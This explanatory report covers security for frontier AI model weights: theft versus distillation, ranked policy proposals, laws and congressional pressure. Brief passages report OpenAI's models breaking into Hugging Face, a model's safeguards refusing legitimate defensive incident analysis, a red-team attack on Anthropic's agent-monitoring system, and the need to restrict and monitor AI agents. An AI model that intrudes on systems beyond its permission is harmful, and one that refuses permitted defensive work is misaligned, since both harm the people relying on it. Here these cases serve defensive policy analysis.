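Unlike stealing the weights, distillation gives the thief an imperfect copy, which the thief has to pay to train. The victim can also see the traffic, which is how Anthropic counted the exchanges. Most importantly, outsiders can't distil a model they can't use, and nobody outside Anthropic can normally use Model 2. To get that model's abilities, a thief needs its weights, access to Anthropic's systems, or both the methods behind it and enough chips to apply them.

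Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect than weights, and they may be worth more than any set of weights to a country with plenty of chips. Measures such as background checks, narrower access and monitoring protect both, but others protect only one. For example, keeping the weights on an isolated server doesn't stop an engineer from describing a new training method to a friend.

This is a good reason to spend some of any new money on preventing distillation and protecting secrets, but the security of the weights should still improve, because stealing them remains the quickest way to get an unreleased model.

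### Does secrecy make the companies harder to check?

If nobody can steal a company's model weights, the company keeps their power to itself. The rules that stop thieves can also prevent people from checking the company's claims. Someone who fears AI companies more than the companies' rivals might therefore prefer weaker security.

Theft would be a bad way to spread that power, because it gives the model to whoever can steal it. In its statement on open-weight models, Anthropic suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that developers train in secret and give only to China's army and its Ministry of State Security. The company has an obvious commercial interest in warning about Chinese AI, but a stolen model could easily end up with the same organizations, and the public would get nothing from it.

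A more practical difficulty is that outside scrutiny can conflict with security. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that independent evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has also called for companies to let independent evaluators into their internal systems. But one of the most important steps towards SL3 is to reduce the number of people with access, and each evaluator is another person whom a foreign state could bribe or impersonate.

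The conflict is smaller than it looks, because evaluators seldom need a copy of the weights. They can test a model, read its logs and interview staff on the company's premises, under the same controls as employees. Under Amodei's proposal, for example, embedded assessors would check on site whether the company was following its security rules, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

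Outsiders can also make a company more secure. A researcher from METR spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

Secrecy does more damage when it hides how good the security is. Redacting the caveats on Anthropic's controls may help keep thieves out, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how strong the programme is. An independent reviewer with the full text could make that judgement without publishing the details. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, had the authority to request an external review of the August report, but thezvi notes that it hadn't done so.

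### Is more research the answer?

People who call weight security neglected often claim both that the weights are badly protected and that the field needs more researchers. The first claim can be true without the second, since the problem may be that developers don't apply security measures that already exist.

The evidence for the first claim is good if the weights must be protected from states. Anthropic's concession, the reported ratings and Rosen's assessment all support it, and neither company has disputed them. One could still argue that the weights don't need that protection, most plausibly because open-weight models will soon catch up. That argument is strongest for models already on sale, and it would fail if the gap between open-weight and closed models widened or if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models.

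The evidence for the second claim depends on the level of protection. A company that wants to complete SL3 mostly needs to do more of what it already knows how to do. RAND named its most urgent measures in 2024 and thought companies could adopt them within a year. Two and a half years later, two of the richest AI companies are at or just below the level that most of those measures belong to. Their rapid growth has given them far more to protect, but they haven't lacked instructions. The more than 18,000 security issues that Anthropic fixed in its own systems also look more like a backlog of work than a gap in knowledge.

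To defend against states, the companies need both kinds of work. RAND believes that a company could use proven technology to run finished models at SL5, which would leave detailed design, construction and a great deal of spending. Training new models at that level is harder. Nobody has a reliable way to detect hidden attacks in training data, or chips that protect their data from a state with physical access. It also isn't clear how researchers could work at a competitive speed on a network with no outside connection. More researchers could make a real difference to these problems. Rinberg and colleagues' method for checking a model's answers shows how much a small team can achieve, though it protects only the companies that install it.

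Research also takes time. If frontier weights become critical to national security in 2027, a chip whose design starts now will arrive too late, and companies will have to rely on what they can install or build from existing parts. If the critical period comes in 2029 or later, work done today on chips and secure training could be decisive. Anyone who expects very rapid AI progress should therefore give more weight to implementation, unless AI also makes security research much faster.

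Doubling the research on theft that Chaver counted would cost perhaps $3 million to $10 million a year, less than Anthropic spends on computing in an average day. At that price, a small chance of a better defence against states is enough to justify it. But the extra researchers wouldn't move OpenAI or Anthropic from just below SL3 to SL4 next year. Reaching SL4 depends on the companies' own engineers and on how much delay their managers will accept. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do a lot more "and should frankly be required to".

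## What has been tried or proposed to enlarge the effort?

Neuberger's call for legal requirements is one of many proposals for strengthening AI security. Gekker and colleagues had experts rate 68 of them in *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026). Few of the leading proposals would quickly add specialists to the field. Most would give companies a stronger reason to use the people they have, or let them borrow expertise and buildings from the government.

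### A ranking of 68 proposals

Gekker and colleagues first invited 30 senior people to interviews. Five accepted, and their ideas helped produce a preliminary list of 60 projects. Fourteen experts (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) then met at a workshop, where they suggested more projects and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts rated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers searched public sources for work already under way.

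The importance scores give great weight to the top rating. A 5 counts as 100 points, a 4 as 10, a 3 as 1, a 2 as nothing and a 1 as minus 10. The formula for cost-effectiveness is:

average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

A project keeps its full score if nobody has started it, and half its score if one effort already exists. The table shows the proposals most relevant to weight security, plus the one with the highest cost-effectiveness.

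| Proposal | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.9 | 0.18 |
| Government threat intelligence for AI companies | 46.8 | 0.14 |
| Confidential computing | 42.7 | 0.02 |
| Public-private partnerships | 38.5 | 0.17 |
| Audits of AI companies' security | 36.8 | 1.74 |
| Tamper-proof hardware module for weights | 35.5 | 0.03 |
| Technical security standards | 32.5 | 0.54 |
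| Government background checks for AI staff | 24.2 | 0.48 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 18.0 | 1.27 |
| Online hub of security resources | 8.8 | 2.29 |

The order of the top five projects means little. If one of the 14 raters had given a project a 5 instead of a 4, its importance score would have risen by at least 6.4 points, which is more than the gap between first place and fifth.

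The two proposals that protect weights most directly, confidential computing and the hardware module, came fourth and eighth in the published list for importance but scored very badly on cost-effectiveness. Both are difficult, and the formula also penalises them for work that others have already started. For example, Microsoft is developing confidential computing with OpenAI, and Amazon is doing so with Anthropic. The penalty makes sense if a new project would duplicate existing ones, but less sense for a technology that needs chips, software and testing from different groups, because each contribution makes the others more useful.

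Several of the people behind the ranking could profit from it. Gekker, Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, and Lahav and Nevo own shares in it. Irregular sells audits and red-teaming, which ranked second and third for cost-effectiveness, and its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another co-author, Everett Smith, co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. The authors disclosed all this, and RAND asked reviewers with no financial stake to look for bias in the method. Workshop participants also gave audits high scores for importance, so commercial interest alone can't easily explain why audits ranked so high.

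### Partnerships and a national sprint

Public-private partnerships address two barriers. Companies have too little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits others, and they can't run a counterintelligence service or a classified site. Gekker and colleagues accept the usual estimates of about one year to reach SL3 and at least five to reach SL5, and they expect private investment to get a company to SL4 in two or three years.

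A partnership could include direct funding, tax incentives, or a promise to buy from companies that reach a verified security level. Partnership contracts in other industries share costs and risks and often last more than 20 years. Gekker and colleagues see the US Department of Energy's laboratories as a natural place to start, because they already guard nuclear material and secret data. Congress has considered a similar public-private cybersecurity partnership for highly capable AI, which GovWin IQ's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists among the draft's provisions.

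Elections and budget cuts could end long contracts early. The contracts could also waste public money on companies like Anthropic, which can afford to complete SL3 without help, so subsidies make the most sense for protection above that level.

Nevo's proposed sprint is a detailed plan for what the government would contribute. The White House would coordinate it over two to three years:

- **Software:** The NSA would pass on its methods for auditing code, and DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure programs and prove that they work correctly.
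- **Hardware:** Agencies would release some of the government's anti-tampering technology, fund secure components and trace where AI hardware comes from. The country might also stockpile critical parts, as it does oil.
- **Staff:** Civilian and defence agencies would design background checks for people with access to sensitive systems.
- **Buildings:** The government would study the feasibility of SL5 data centres, build small pilots and then full-scale sites, which it would own.
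- **Testing and intelligence:** Every quarter, the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command would attack important AI systems with undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and stolen insider credentials.

The quarterly attacks would let AI companies benefit from experts on state attacks whom they can't easily hire. Government teams could test several companies without leaving their agencies or publicly revealing their methods.

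The pilot sites could be useful long before the country has a full SL5 data centre. They would run finished models but not train new ones, and could house a model in an emergency if a company discovered after training that it was critical to national security. Nevo asks for hardware research to reach at least level 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which is well short of a finished product. The sprint would therefore leave much of the manufacturing and construction for later, which is why its schedule is compatible with the five-year estimate for SL5.

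Nevo estimates that the full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars but doesn't estimate the cost of the rest of the plan. The plan also depends on agencies that may not be ready for it. CAISI, for example, would help test hardware, write access rules and study the secure data centre. Representative Ro Khanna asked the commerce secretary in August 2026 why CAISI had no permanent leader, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026).

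### Intelligence, vetting and deterrence

Companies defend themselves mostly on their own, so an attack that one discovers can work again on another. Gekker and colleagues suggest an information-sharing centre like those that banks, hospitals and energy companies use. Members would pay fees, report incidents and near misses, and receive warnings from the government. Free Press Journal reports that Rosen also wants companies to have access to classified threat assessments.

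Legal risk may be the first obstacle, because competitors that exchange information worry about antitrust law and about liability for what they admit. Governments could offer legal protection for reports made in good faith. The centre would also hold a list of AI companies' weaknesses, which would make it an attractive target for attackers. A company warned about how a state could break into its systems would still need engineers to fix the weakness.

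Government vetting would help with sharing classified intelligence, which requires people with clearances, and with stopping insiders, who are one of the hardest threats to stop. Government investigators can look into finances, foreign contacts and travel, and lying to them can be a crime, while an ordinary employer mostly checks criminal records and past jobs. A lighter option would use some of the government's checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a formal clearance.

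Vetting could also make the field smaller. Many AI researchers and engineers are foreign, and some Americans would turn down a job that required a polygraph test or questions about their mental health if they could get a similar job without either. Companies can lose fewer people by reserving the strictest checks for the few who have access to the weights.

Deterrence needs hardly any security engineers, which may be part of its appeal. The United States would prepare sanctions or other penalties for states that steal or sabotage models, and announce enough of the policy to make them hesitate. No office is currently responsible for writing this policy. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies that stole American intellectual property, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of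 open-weight models*, but his remark was not a settled policy.

The experts disagreed about deterrence more than about most proposals, even though it ranked first in importance. Its obvious weakness is that a theft has to be detected before anyone can be punished for it. Even then, the government may know who was responsible but be unable to prove it publicly without exposing its sources.

### What the law requires

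By late 2026 several laws covered weight security, but none of the main ones obliged every frontier company to reach a particular level.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | What it requires for weights | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering | No minimum level |
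| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign it | Name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and put suitable protections in place | Signing is voluntary, and the company sets much of the goal |
| Section 1513 of the US defence act for 2026 | Companies that develop, run, store or host AI for the Pentagon | Follow a Pentagon security framework, once it exists | Applies only to AI that the Pentagon acquires |

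SB 53 mainly requires companies to describe their security measures and follow them, so a company with weak security could comply by describing it accurately. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which itself requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and allows much larger fines.

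Arnold objects to relying on disclosure because a company can publish its plans and still run its laboratory like an ordinary technology business. But disclosure at least gives regulators and journalists a promise they can check.

The American defence law, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), could go furthest. It calls for a security framework that explicitly covers model weights. The framework's strictest requirements, for the systems that attract the most capable hackers, must provide protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. But the Pentagon must also weigh security against how much it would slow AI development. The section sets no deadline for the framework, only for a progress report within 180 days of the act's passage in December 2025.

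Mondaq's analysis predicts that the requirements will become part of the Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors. But they would protect a model's weights only if they covered every copy, or if the Pentagon had a model of its own. If a company kept one copy in a very secure building for the Pentagon and the same model in twenty ordinary data centres for everyone else, a thief would target one of the twenty.

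Other American measures leave weight security mostly to the companies. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, deals with access to new models before release. It set up what the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls a voluntary partnership to find and repair software flaws. Illinois has passed a bill requiring annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). A draft federal law would also require audits, but it would override state laws on AI development for three years. Depending on its final wording, it could replace some of the duties in California and Illinois.

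A stricter law could require SL3 now and SL4 by a fixed date. Security would then be less of a competitive disadvantage, because the law would delay every American company. But RAND presented its levels as guidelines and said they shouldn't be part of a compliance regime. Inspectors would also need a reliable way to test whether a company had reached SL4, and they would come from the same small pool of specialists. Gekker and colleagues warn that badly designed audits lead companies to optimise for the checklist. That is a good reason to develop audit methods first, though waiting for perfect ones would leave the present incentives in place.

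### Pressure from Congress

Politicians paid much more attention to AI companies' security after the hacking incidents of summer 2026. Their questions ranged well beyond weights:

- In August, Greg Casar led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security lapses. Both replied, but Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) describes the answers as falling short of the transparency the members had asked for.
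- In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to take up legislation on AI oversight and security at once. The House was about to leave for the election campaign, FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* notes, and President Trump had just called fears about AI a hoax.
- Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks asked nine AI companies how they guard against Chinese espionage, dishonest insiders and breaches involving model information, according to Traders Union's *Senate Judiciary leaders press AI companies to tighten safeguards against Chinese espionage*.
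- Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, wrote to five AI companies in the autumn.

Neuberger's call for requirements followed in December. Anthropic responded to the same Financial Times report by describing its existing measures. Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* quotes a spokesperson on the delayed training run, the dozens of employees moved to security and new limits on the computers used for development. Ynet had no immediate answer from OpenAI, but ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) included one. In their reported replies, neither company accepted or rejected a legal requirement.

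A company's lawyers can answer a letter in a few days. Subpoenas are harder to answer vaguely, and the Democrats will be able to issue them when they take control of both houses in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes promises of AI oversight from incoming committee chairs, but also a dispute over whether a special panel should take the subject away from existing committees. Hearings could reveal how many people guard the weights, a number no company has been willing to publish.

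The next defence act is the most likely early route for new rules. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version and a Senate committee had approved another. But in November, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, much of the pressure to change the bill concerned exports of AI chips. Keeping chips from China makes stolen weights harder to use at scale but doesn't help prevent the theft.

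### Grants and new technical groups

Grants mainly address the shortage of groups that turn proposals into working technology. They are the cheapest remedy discussed here, since a few million dollars a year would double the outside work on preventing weight theft. It is unclear what a small group can finish without a chip factory or a frontier company's computing cluster.

The hardware module would hold the weights and do all the computing with them inside one sealed device. It would accept questions and return answers but have no command for copying the weights. Banks use simpler sealed devices to protect encryption keys. An AI version would need an accelerator comparable to a full graphics chip. Gekker and colleagues suggest that it should slow the model by less than 10 percent, and they cite estimates of 18 months to four years for the tamper resistance alone.

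An ordinary research grant would not pay for all of that, but it could pay for the early step of working out how much a model's answers reveal about its weights and how to limit this. A few specialists in hardware security, machine learning and privacy could do this with published models. Small groups could also write common software for checking that secure chips from different makers are genuine, or measure how much confidential computing slows a model on chips that companies already own.

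Companies may not adopt this work either, so before paying for the second year, funders would do well to ask which company has agreed to test a prototype.

### Can AI supply the missing labour?

AI already does a lot of security work, including finding flaws for Anthropic and the developers of Firefox, and it can help defenders during an attack. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, its staff tried to analyse the intrusion with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish defence from attack. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and contained the intrusion very quickly.

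How much this helps depends on how much of the remaining work AI can speed up. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 percent of the work needed to reach SL4 is software and AI makes that part ten times faster. The total falls from 100 units to 46, so the company finishes in a little under half the time, and 40 of those 46 units are work that AI didn't speed up.

Much of that part is physical. Gekker and colleagues note that an AI attacker can't plug in a USB device or follow someone through a secure door without human help. A defending agent has the same limitation. It can draft the plans for a shielded room, but people have to build the room, inspect arriving equipment and escort visitors. Managers also have to decide which researchers lose access to the weights and how much delay the company will accept. AI can inform these decisions, but researchers may still dislike them.

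Attackers can use the same tools, often sooner. Nevo points out that defenders have to evaluate a new tool, get approval and coordinate its rollout across critical systems, while an attacker can try it at once. An AI company has one advantage, since it can search its own systems with its newest model before outsiders can use that model. This helps little if the company finds flaws faster than its engineers can safely repair them.

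AI has also created new work for defenders. In early December the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, ProtoThema reports, though US authorities said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Companies encrypt stored weights and use digital signatures to verify the machines that decrypt them. If the discoveries weaken any of these methods, the same scarce engineers will have to replace it.

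An AI agent that repairs the servers holding model weights needs some of a trusted engineer's permissions, and a company may run thousands of copies that work too fast for human supervisors to follow. Someone has to restrict and monitor these agents, but Chaver found only five to 15 people in the world working on that problem.
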